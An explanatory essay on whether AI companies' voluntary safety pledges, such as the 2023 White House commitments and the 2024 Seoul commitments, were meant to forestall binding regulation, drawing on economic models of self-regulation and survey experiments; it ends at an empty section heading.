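# Voluntary AI safety frameworks as a strategy to forestall binding regulation

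## What did AI developers promise, and what is the claim about their motive?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about its own conduct that no law requires and no regulator enforces as such. Binding regulation means statutes or rules that impose legal duties and penalties for breach. Since 2023, frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability) have made a series of voluntary commitments, usually with a government as host and usually while lawmakers somewhere were working on a statute. The best known are the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The latest is an accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

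Some critics think the companies made these promises to forestall regulation, meaning to make laws less likely, later or weaker by acting first. The officials who negotiated the early pledges described them as groundwork for law, and so did at least one of the companies. Both sides rely on the same few documents, whose wording matters to the dispute.

### The White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July Biden brought those four companies to the White House, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta. The day's fact sheet is preserved as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. It announced that the seven companies had agreed to eight commitments, and that the administration was drafting an executive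 order and would pursue bipartisan legislation.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full list. Under safety, the companies promised to red-team their models (probe them for dangerous behaviour, using both staff and outside experts) and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. Under security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers a model needs to run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments, under trust, were to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and pictures, publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models, prioritize research on societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

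Some of these promises are firmer than others. An outsider can check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but can hardly check whether it has kept a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, notes that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the most important decision, whether to release a model.

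The pledge was also narrow in scope. Its commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, and it listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the current frontier. Those commitments therefore covered no publicly available model on the day of signing.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The administration changed the scope for this group, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies the relevant promises to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. It probably did so because several of the new signatories were not competing to build the world's strongest model, so the July wording might never have required anything of them. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

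The commitments included no mechanism for checking whether companies kept them. The Associated Press noted on the first day, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the signatories' public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They found it very uneven and called the missing monitoring mechanism a key design flaw.

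The government played a large part in creating these pledges. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Biden, Harris and other officials formulated the terms in consultation with technology executives, and that the companies may already have been following most of them. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) she could imagine that the White House felt stymied by a split Congress, could do little to regulate, and wanted to look active. Bender was guessing, but any account of the companies' motives has to allow for the possibility that the pledges existed because the administration could not get a law passed, and not because the companies were trying to stop one.

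### The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

One of the July promises was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards. On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint statement, *Frontier Model Forum* (OpenAI, 2023), listed four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with groups such as policymakers and academics, and to support the use of AI to address large social problems. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum is a mild form of industry self-regulation, since the founders mentioned no power to discipline members.

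Whether the Forum is also a lobby depends on how lobbying is defined. Confino (2023), in the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members...*, called it possibly the first real lobby for AI. The article quoted Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer and author of a book on lobbying, who applies the term to any organised attempt to influence policymaking. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum says that it "does not engage in lobbying" and describes itself as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, funded by fees from its member firms. It does send comments to the US government. Its publication list includes a March 2025 response to the request for information on a federal AI Action Plan and several comments on technical guidance, and at least some of these would count as lobbying under Fagan's definition. The Forum's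 disclaimer also doesn't cover its members, which remain free to lobby under their own names.

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Seoul commitments, which came out of a summit the two governments held that month. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

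Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

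That last undertaking, to stop, is much stronger than anything in the White House text, but it is heavily qualified. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may change its approach later if it publicly explains the change, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details where it judges the harm from disclosure to be out of proportion to the benefit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of AI governance that covers both the White House and the Seoul pledges, found that self-reporting was the only form of accountability and that companies revised their commitments unilaterally. The main duty was also not new for three of the sixteen companies. METR, a research group that tests AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already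 released such policies before the summit.

Governments were preparing binding rules throughout this period. China had issued rules on generative AI about a week before the White House event, Quartz reported, and the European Union had produced a new draft of its AI Act the month before. American lawmakers, by contrast, were still gathering information and were not close to a national AI law, according to Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a legal commentary from the same weeks.

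| Pledge | Date | Binding measures pending or newly issued |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, first seven companies | 21 July 2023 | EU AI Act (draft June 2023, passed May 2024); Chinese generative AI rules (July 2023); US executive order (late 2023) |
| Frontier Model Forum | 26 July 2023 | EU AI Act; US executive order |
| White House commitments, eight more companies | 12 September 2023 | EU AI Act; US executive order |
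| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | EU AI Act (passed May 2024); California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047 (introduced February 2024) |

The dates of the pledges alone prove little about motive, because some government was working on a rule in nearly every month of the period, and a pledge on almost any date would have coincided with that work. The dates do rule out a few possibilities. For instance, the Seoul commitments came too late to stop the EU from passing its AI Act, although they could still have influenced how officials applied it.

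### The clause about future regulation

The White House signatories said they intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". People on both sides of the argument can cite this clause as support.

The pledge can be read as a bridge, a stopgap until the expected law replaces it. The surrounding text supports this reading. The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". OpenAI took a similar position in *Moving AI governance forward*, where Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, noted that policymakers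 were considering new laws for highly capable systems and presented the commitments as a contribution of "specific and concrete practices" to that discussion.

But the same clause also works as a substitute for law. It has no end date, and it does not oblige companies to support the regulations it mentions or even to refrain from opposing them. If no such regulations arrive, the pledge continues, and opponents of a bill can point out that the companies already do what it would require. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, a Tech Policy Press commentary of the period, warned that regulation could take a long time in the United States. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomed the pledges as a valuable first step in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence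 Companies* (2023), but insisted that the step "must lead towards future binding regulations". The researchers at GovAI thought it unclear how much force voluntary commitments would ultimately have.

Later events have shown how loosely the clause is worded. Biden's executive order of late 2023 required developers to report on systems more advanced than any that then existed, a requirement that partly overlapped with the pledges. The next administration rescinded the order in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out, were never undone. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties arguably cover "substantially the same issues" as several of the eight commitments. The clause names no jurisdiction, so it is unclear whether a European law can end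 an American pledge.

So the clause is poor evidence of motive, because a company could have signed it whether it wanted legislation or hoped there would never be any.

### The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

The strong form of the claim is that developers made these pledges to prevent laws from passing. Linda Griffin, then head of public policy at Mozilla, came close to saying this three weeks after the White House event in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023). She wrote that large companies were assuring lawmakers that they knew what was right, as they had at the birth of the internet and of social media. Her argument is an analogy with those earlier episodes, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, competes with some of the signatories.

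Weaker forms of the claim are easier to believe, and a pledge can have four distinct effects on a law.

A pledge can replace a law when lawmakers decide the promise is good enough and drop the matter, or delay one when they decide to wait and see how the promise works out. Either can happen without bad faith, since legislators may want to see what the companies do before writing rules, and the companies may mean to keep their word.

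A pledge can also *dilute* a law by setting the list of topics before the legislature draws up its own. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made this kind of complaint in the institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards amid fears over pace of change*. She argued that the White House list covered problems "comfortable to business as usual" and left out others, such as competition, that might affect the companies' business models.

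Finally, a pledge can *prepare* a law by supplying tested practices and ready wording that make the statute easier to write and pass. Makanju described this effect, and there is some sign of it in academic work on regulation. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) examined nine safety practices and asked how specifically a law should prescribe each. Six of the nine, including red-teaming, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated material, correspond closely to White House commitments.

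The first three effects forestall regulation and the fourth does the opposite, but dilution and preparation can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a legislature makes a voluntary pledge legally binding. The pledge prepared the law if the legislature would otherwise have passed nothing, but diluted it if the legislature would otherwise have passed something tougher. The text of the law would be the same in both cases. A single pledge can also delay a law in one country while preparing one in another.

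Much of the public argument also runs together three separate claims, about intent, use and effect.

Public statements are weak evidence of what the developers meant to achieve, since a company would announce its support for sensible rules whether it wanted to block legislation or inform it. Internal documents, private messages to officials and testimony from people who took part would be much stronger evidence. Lobbying that contradicted a company's public position would also help, though it would not show whether the company made the pledge in order to block legislation. The signatories may also have had different aims. Sixteen companies signed the White House text, from OpenAI to Adobe, and they had different reasons to fear a law.

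Use means citing a pledge as a reason against a law. It is the easiest of the three to establish, because hearings, letters to legislators and veto messages leave a written record. Use does not establish intent, because a legislator who dislikes regulation can cite a developer's pledge even if the developer never wanted it used that way.

A pledge had an effect if it changed the fate of a law, so the evidence has to bear on what would have happened without the pledge. Good evidence would be a sponsor who withdraws a bill and gives the pledge as the reason, an amendment that replaces a duty in the draft with the wording of the pledge, or a difference between similar legislatures of which only one had a pledge to point to. The absence of a law is not enough, because the legislature might not have passed one anyway. Mondaq's commentary described Congress as far from passing a national AI statute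 in July 2023, when the pledges seven companies had made at the White House were only days old and could have had little influence.

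## How could a voluntary promise head off a law?

Campaigners for a new law have to raise money, recruit supporters and press legislators, often for years, and they will do so only if the law looks worth the effort. An industry can therefore try to head off a law by voluntarily improving its conduct until the law would add too little to justify that effort.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) turned this idea into a formal model. The model borrows from the economics of market entry, where an established company keeps out a competitor by investing so heavily that the newcomer would lose money. In the political version, the newcomers are consumers, who enter politics by organising at some cost to themselves. The industry keeps them out by overinvesting in things that benefit consumers, such as cleaner production.

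The same paper found some support for the model in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by rising membership in conservation groups. The measure is indirect, and members of conservation groups may also shop differently, so companies may have been responding to their customers. Still, the finding fits the model's first step, in which companies respond to the threat of law, meaning the chance they see that a binding rule will pass if they do nothing.

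### A worked example

Suppose a law would give the public 100 units of safety benefit. The industry can instead make a pledge at any level *s* from 0 to 10. A pledge at level *s* gives the public 10*s* units, so a pledge at level 10 would match the law. The public gives up 30 units to campaign for the law. If the campaign succeeds, the law replaces the pledge and the public gets the full 100 units. If it fails, the public still gets the 10*s* units from the pledge.

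Let *p* be the chance that a campaign succeeds. Campaigning is then worthwhile only if

*p* × (100 − 10*s*) > 30

The term in brackets is the gap between the law and the pledge, which the industry wants to shrink. The smallest pledge that stops the campaign is *s* = 10 − 3/*p*.

If the campaign is sure to succeed, a pledge of 7 removes the incentive to campaign, because the law would add only 30 units and the campaign costs 30. If the chance of success is one in two, a pledge of 4 is enough, because the law would add 60 units and half of that is 30. If the chance is one in four, the industry needs no pledge, because a one-in-four chance of gaining 100 units is worth only 25, less than the campaign costs.

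| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Smallest pledge that stops it | Public's benefit if companies keep the pledge | Public's expected net benefit from campaigning if there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 70 | 70 |
| 75% | 6 | 60 | 45 |
| 50% | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 25 | 10 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Companies promise less when the threat of law is weaker, and the same applies if the threat weakens after they have made a promise. If they promise 7 when a law looks certain and its chances later fall to one in two, the threat of legislation no longer gives them a reason to stay above 4.

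In this example, the last two columns show that when companies forestall a law with a pledge they keep, the public is never worse off than campaigning would have left it, and is usually better off. At even odds, the public gets 40 units for certain instead of a gamble worth 20. The industry also gains, because it operates at level 4 and avoids an even chance of having to operate at level 10. Both sides gain because nobody spends 30 units on a campaign.

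Campaigners respond to the pledge they believe, so a promise can head off a law even if the companies break it. Suppose a law is certain to pass if people campaign for it. The public believes a pledge of 7 and doesn't campaign, but the companies deliver only 2, which leaves the public with 20 units. If people had seen through the pledge, they would have campaigned, won the law and ended up with 70. The public therefore loses most when it believes a pledge that companies don't keep, and the loss is largest where a law had the best chance of passing.

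Wang and colleagues list several ways companies can exploit the lack of penalties in AI pledges: they can claim to take part and do nothing, carry out only some of what they promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. The last is a particular problem here, because people who cannot check a pledge may keep trusting it for years.

The example also treats the industry as a single company. But every developer benefits if a law fails, including those that spent nothing on keeping the pledge, so each would like the others to bear the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on AI liability insurance, calls this a classic free-rider problem and concludes that companies need some way to police each other. It describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible start, but one with a very long way to go to match INPO, the body through which American nuclear operators inspect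 one another. Holdouts may also make the public think less of a pledge. In survey experiments described by Malhotra (2019), people cared more about how many companies joined than about how much they promised.

Campaigners also have a free-rider problem, since everyone benefits from a safety law whether or not they helped to pass it. That makes organising more expensive, which helps the industry. If campaigning cost 50 units instead of 30, a pledge of 5 would be enough to stop even a campaign that was sure to win.

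### Delay, and governments with few options

The worked example gives the public a single decision, but real regulators can wait to see what companies do, and companies can wait to see whether the regulator is serious. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled this as a game over time with public regulation, self-regulation (rules an industry sets and enforces for itself) and activist boycotts. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. This is probably because a regulator who expects companies to act has less reason to hurry, while companies gain by holding back until the threat of regulation is close.

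When there is no active regulator, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end a boycott. Private politics, the paper's term for activism and self-regulation, then helps activists and hurts companies. When a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to forestall public rules, and private politics benefits them at the activists' expense. This makes sense because any concession is a gain for activists if nobody is going to regulate, but the same concession may take the place of a stronger rule if a regulator is ready to act.

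Egorov and Harstad say their predictions fit a pattern in which the United States relies more on self-regulation and activism, and Europe more on public regulation. That pattern is very broad, and differences in legal tradition could account for much of it. For AI, the more useful point is that the same pledge can make regulation more or less likely, depending on how close a legislature was to acting.

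Governments sometimes ask for a voluntary pledge because they have no better option. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements in which governments offer companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a cheap and superior way to avoid inefficient regulation. In his more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible, in which case the pledge is not what prevented the tax.

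This corresponds to the bottom rows of the table, where companies don't need to offer campaigners anything but may still accept a weak promise in exchange for an appearance at the White House. It is also close to Emily Bender's guess about why the Biden administration sought the 2023 commitments. A weak pledge could therefore mean either that the industry offered the minimum that would stop a law or that the government had no law to threaten it with.

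### How a promise can bring a law closer

Legislators often hesitate to impose a duty because they do not know what it would cost or whether anyone can meet it. A company that already meets the duty helps answer both questions, which can make a law more likely.

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, worked out when a company would do this on purpose. His model has two companies, two periods and a government that wants to maximise social welfare. Each company can use a dirty technology or a clean but more expensive one. Both companies know what the clean technology costs, but the government does not. One company can run the clean technology more cheaply than the other.

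Suppose a law requiring the clean technology would bring society a net gain of 20 if the technology is cheap and a net loss of 20 if it is expensive. The government thinks there is a 30% chance that it is cheap. It therefore expects an average loss of 8 from the law and does not regulate the industry.

The first company now adopts the clean technology voluntarily. If a company would do this only when the technology is cheap, the government can infer that it is cheap, and it passes the law in the second period. The law raises the first company's costs but raises its rival's costs more, and the first company adopts early to gain from that difference.

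The company cannot get the same result by asking for a law. Denicolò assumes that the company would profit from regulation whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive, so it would ask in either case and the government would learn nothing from the request. The government can learn only from conduct that costs the company money. Applied to AI, this means that signing a pledge or telling a Senate committee that you welcome regulation should carry little weight compared with spending money on tests and security.

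A pledge that helps bring about a law can serve the signatories' commercial interests just as well as one that blocks it. In one version of the model, an established company adopts the clean technology early so that a law will keep a newcomer out of the market. In some of the model's equilibria, a high-cost company sometimes imitates a low-cost one, and companies may exceed their obligations even when a tougher law would do more harm than good.

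Companies may also want their rivals bound because each would spend more on safety if it could be sure the others would too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, a legal minimum on safety makes the technology safer and leaves both companies better off, an outcome neither would have reached alone. The paper concludes that rational developers might seek regulation as a guarantee of mutual commitment. But if the minimum is too low, the general-purpose developer can cut its own spending on safety, and the result can be less safe than with no rule. This is a reason for concern about pledges that lead to a weakened law.

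Finally, legislators can use a pledge's wording in a bill, and companies that already follow a testing procedure will find it hard to call that procedure unworkable. The economic models described here leave out drafting, but the worked example can include it. Suppose a law has an even chance of passing and the industry pledges 4, just enough to stop a campaign. If the pledge also shows that the duty is practical, and so raises the law's chances to 75%, the industry would need to pledge 6 to stop the campaign. A pledge reduces what a law would add but may also make the law easier to pass, and which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

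Voluntary action can make a law less likely, but it can also expose a company to stricter enforcement if one passes. Maxwell's *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* models this choice for a company with low compliance costs. If the company does as little as the rest of its industry, it reduces the risk of a law only somewhat but preserves its chance of flexible treatment. If it does a great deal, it reduces the risk further but reveals its low costs and becomes a target for strict enforcement. The model relies on some convenient simplifications, such as assuming that activist groups cannot challenge a regulator's leniency in court. It still suggests one reason companies might like joint pledges with a common list of modest promises, because no company has to reveal how much more it could do.

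### Promises with penalties in an AI race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied an alternative to both a law and an unenforced promise in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Under this arrangement, companies are free to make a commitment but face a sanction if they break it.

The model is a race between two teams for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has probability *p*ᵣ of losing all its gains in a disaster. The prize is so large that the running costs hardly matter. If both teams are safe, each expects half the prize. If both are unsafe, that half is multiplied by *s* because they finish sooner and by (1 − *p*ᵣ) because they may lose everything. The teams are therefore better off both being safe than both being unsafe when *p*ᵣ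 is above 1 − 1/*s*.

A team deciding for itself is more tempted to take risks, because an unsafe team racing a safe one wins the whole prize. Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy does best, and safety won out only when *p*ᵣ was above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, the value in their main examples, that threshold is about 78%, and the threshold below which risk-taking is better for the teams collectively is about 33%. Between the two, everyone would do better if all were safe, but competition pushes them to take risks.

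If sanctions apply to all unsafe conduct, those that are effective and easy to impose suppress risk-taking even in the low-risk zone, which the paper calls over-regulation. Less effective sanctions leave much of the dilemma unsolved. A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would have to know the risk in advance, and with a new technology it probably does not.

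Optional commitments work better in both zones. Before racing, each team may offer to commit to safety, and the agreement holds only if both accept. Teams that refuse can take risks without punishment. In the low-risk zone most teams do refuse, and innovation continues. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the winning strategy is to commit, behave safely towards a partner that also commits, punish a partner that breaks the agreement, and take risks against a team that refuses. A team therefore gains no head start by refusing. The results were similar when an outside institution punished the teams that broke the agreement.

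This result gives only limited support for voluntary AI pledges over law, because the model assumes severe enforcement. Someone can always identify a team that broke its commitment and slow it down. In the main examples, the sanction reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a safe team, so the cheat loses the race. When Han and colleagues halved the sanction in the version with an outside institution, safety in the dilemma zone got worse. When punishing another team also set the punisher back heavily, some cheats survived. They suggest using legal contracts to hold companies to their commitments. Companies could choose whether to enter such contracts but would then be bound by them, unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, which remain voluntary after companies join.

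*Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing AI models while they are in use, shows how far the industry is from such enforcement. It describes self-regulation, such as the White House commitments, as relying on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Self-regulation was the weakest of the four scenarios it compares, and the only one that ruled out any of the governance mechanisms. Three of the mechanisms need a trusted outside party to vouch for the results, which an industry that only polices itself does not have.

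The race model also includes only the teams' own gains and losses. In a disaster, the risk-taker loses its winnings and nobody outside the race is harmed. The claim that risk-taking is collectively better below 33% depends on this assumption, which few people who worry about severe AI risks would accept. If the public bore part of the damage, the zone in which sanctions count as over-regulation would shrink.

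### What each mechanism predicts

The two mechanisms lead to different expectations about what companies and legislators do before and after a pledge.

| What to look at | If pledges forestall law | If pledges prepare law |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Pledges get stronger as the threat of law rises and weaker as it recedes | Companies keep or extend their pledges even when the threat is low, and a tougher law follows |
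| Content | The pledge goes just far enough that a law seems not worth the effort | The pledge is costly to keep and shows that a legal duty would be workable |
| Signatories | Most of the industry, since a holdout could revive the campaign | Companies with low compliance costs, ahead of their rivals |
| Legislators | They drop or postpone bills and give the pledge as a reason | They copy the pledge into bills and cite it as proof that companies can comply |
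| Lobbying | Signatories oppose bills that would make their own promises binding | Signatories support such bills, especially where these bind rivals with higher costs |

Lyon describes another pattern among governments with few options, in which the pledge comes after legislation has stalled, requires little, and does not affect the law's chances of passing.

Some of this evidence is less decisive than it looks. Denicolò cites American energy and clean-air laws that followed voluntary improvements by companies, and notes that DuPont and the oil company Arco openly called for stricter rules. Yet he concedes that when a law follows voluntary action, companies may instead have been trying to forestall it, and either failed or partly succeeded by making it milder.

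Lobbying is probably the most informative item in the table, particularly on bills that would codify a pledge by turning an existing voluntary practice into a legal duty. A company that already keeps its promise would spend little more to comply with such a bill, and its rivals would be bound too, so its opposition would be hard to reconcile with the idea that it made the pledge to prepare the way for a law. Support is less informative because a company may back a bill that matches its pledge in order to head off a stricter one. We can check this by looking at what the company did when the stricter bill was also under consideration.

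## Has self-regulation reduced the demand for laws in experiments and in other industries?

The economic models assume that people who want a law lose interest in it once companies begin to fix the problem themselves. Researchers have tested this in survey experiments by telling randomly chosen respondents about a company's voluntary efforts, then comparing their support for a law with that of respondents who were told nothing. The results conflict, and most of the effects are small. The history of other industries includes what lawmakers did in the years after companies made voluntary pledges, which surveys cannot measure, but it is harder to interpret because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledges.

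### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports the best-known experiments, which covered three groups that demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, an American bird conservation society, helped the researchers reach the activists. Participants read about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, and relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The activists are the closest match to the campaigners in the economic models, who give up when a law would add too little.

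The effect depended on how many companies took part. In a working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) wrote that it appeared "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". The published article makes the weaker claim that the effect was strongest when every company joined. If a large part of an industry refused to join a pledge, the pledge would not help prevent strict rules according to the earlier wording, but it might still have a smaller effect according to the published one.

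Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They ran two studies of politically contested practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and found that support for a law requiring a practice could rise after companies announced that they were adopting it. The effect varied with people's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe an earlier finding of this kind as a moderate increase, seen particularly among conservatives. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance standards.)

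Both results can be true, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already announced. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the companies' own programmes, such as a complete ban on neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. A supermarket chain that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, which helps a bill that would require every chain to do the same. But it might also persuade people that a much tougher animal welfare law is unnecessary. If so, a pledge moves support away from strict bills and towards bills that codify the pledge.

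The number of companies that make a commitment may matter too. One company's announcement can draw attention to a problem that its competitors are still ignoring, while a promise by the whole industry suggests that the problem is under control.

Kim and colleagues tried to settle the matter with two larger studies, which together had over 2,800 participants chosen to represent the American population. They reasoned that a voluntary effort can change people's beliefs about how credible the company is, whether a law is needed, whether it is feasible, and how serious the problem is. Because some of these changes could raise support for a law and others could lower it, they expected little overall effect.

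In their first study, some participants read about Coca-Cola's publicised pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Participants also read that the company supported a bill on refundable bottle deposits, read that it opposed the bill, or read nothing about its position. The researchers could present either position truthfully because Coca-Cola had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. Participants who read about them rated Coca-Cola as more moral and credible, but were no more persuaded by its position on the bill.

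Kim and colleagues designed the second study to make it as easy as possible for a pledge to change people's minds. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides about which few people have fixed opinions and for which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. They described Walmart's efforts to reduce their use, added praise from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or about 5 points when they compared each person's answers before and after. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support for a law, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support.

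Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of an industry-wide programme. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a result on the edge of statistical significance. This is good evidence that company pledges have little effect on public opinion on insecticides. The new studies only covered the public, so they don't show whether the original results for activists and officials would hold up.

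### Credible pledges and exposed ones

Research in Switzerland, where voters decide some of these questions directly, has found larger effects. The Responsible Business Initiative was a proposal to make companies based there follow human rights and environmental standards abroad, and to make them liable in Swiss courts for damage they caused. *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (Meyer, 2019) describes an ETH Zurich survey of more than 3,000 citizens from November 2018. About 60% said they would vote for the initiative and 18% against. In a hypothetical scenario in which companies took strong voluntary measures, the predicted yes vote fell to between 50% and 55%.

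*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) examined the same proposal in an experiment on 1,564 people. Self-regulation reduced support for state intervention, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

In the November 2020 vote, 50.7% of voters supported the initiative, but it failed because it also needed a majority of the cantons. A weaker law from parliament took its place, with reporting duties and no new liability. Support for Swiss initiatives often falls during a campaign, so the result does not confirm the experiments. But a proposal with 60% of the vote would probably have carried the cantons too, so a shift of 5 or 10 points can decide whether a strict law passes.

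If credibility matters, exposing a weak pledge ought to revive the demand for a law. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this using a simple formula from earlier work with the same colleagues:

*R* = *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*))

*R* is the public's demand for more regulation. It rises with *P*, how much good people think further regulation would do, and falls with *M*, how costly they think further action by companies would be. *P* and *M* both depend on *L*, how much people think companies are already doing. When *L* rises, people expect a new law to add less and further action to cost more, so *R* falls. Most people cannot check what companies do, so they judge by cues, such as whether protecting the environment would also be profitable.

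Accusing a company of greenwashing, or exaggerating its environmental record, should therefore lower *L* and raise *R*. Kolcava tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read that retailers were cutting plastic waste or that car importers were cutting emissions, and some of them then read an accusation of greenwashing. The retailers had in fact promised a fairly small cut in packaging, equal to almost 5% of household plastic waste.

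The accusation lowered people's opinion of the companies' efforts but hardly changed their demand for new laws. People on the political right, whose existing views clashed most with the accusation, were more likely than others to respond by supporting regulation. Kolcava concluded that shifts in public opinion are unlikely to restrain companies, and that organised petitions and campaigns remain important.

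This result weakens one of the remedies that critics of AI pledges rely on. Wang and colleagues found that the White House signatories kept their promises unevenly, which could embarrass the companies without creating much new demand for a statute. But if people's opinion of company conduct has so little influence on which laws they want, a favourable opinion should not reduce their demand for laws very much either.

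*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. Researchers offered some people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured political donations and voting intentions. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation and may have raised it slightly, and a British version gave similar results. The experiment concerns people's own investments rather than company promises, but it also tests whether people who see something being done stop asking for a law.

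None of these experiments was about AI. In Kim and colleagues' studies, company efforts changed public support for a law by about 5 points at most, while the strong measures described in the 2018 Swiss survey cut the predicted yes vote by 5 to 10 points. The effect of an AI pledge on public opinion would probably depend on how credible the pledge was and how strict the proposed law was. Kim and colleagues say their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts make companies more credible to regulators, or lead activists to target companies instead of governments. An AI pledge could have a large effect in either of these ways even if the public ignored it. Only one of the experiments tested officials, and it used environmental programmes. A local official answering a survey is also in a very different position from a senator deciding whether to advance an AI bill.

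### Chemicals after Bhopal

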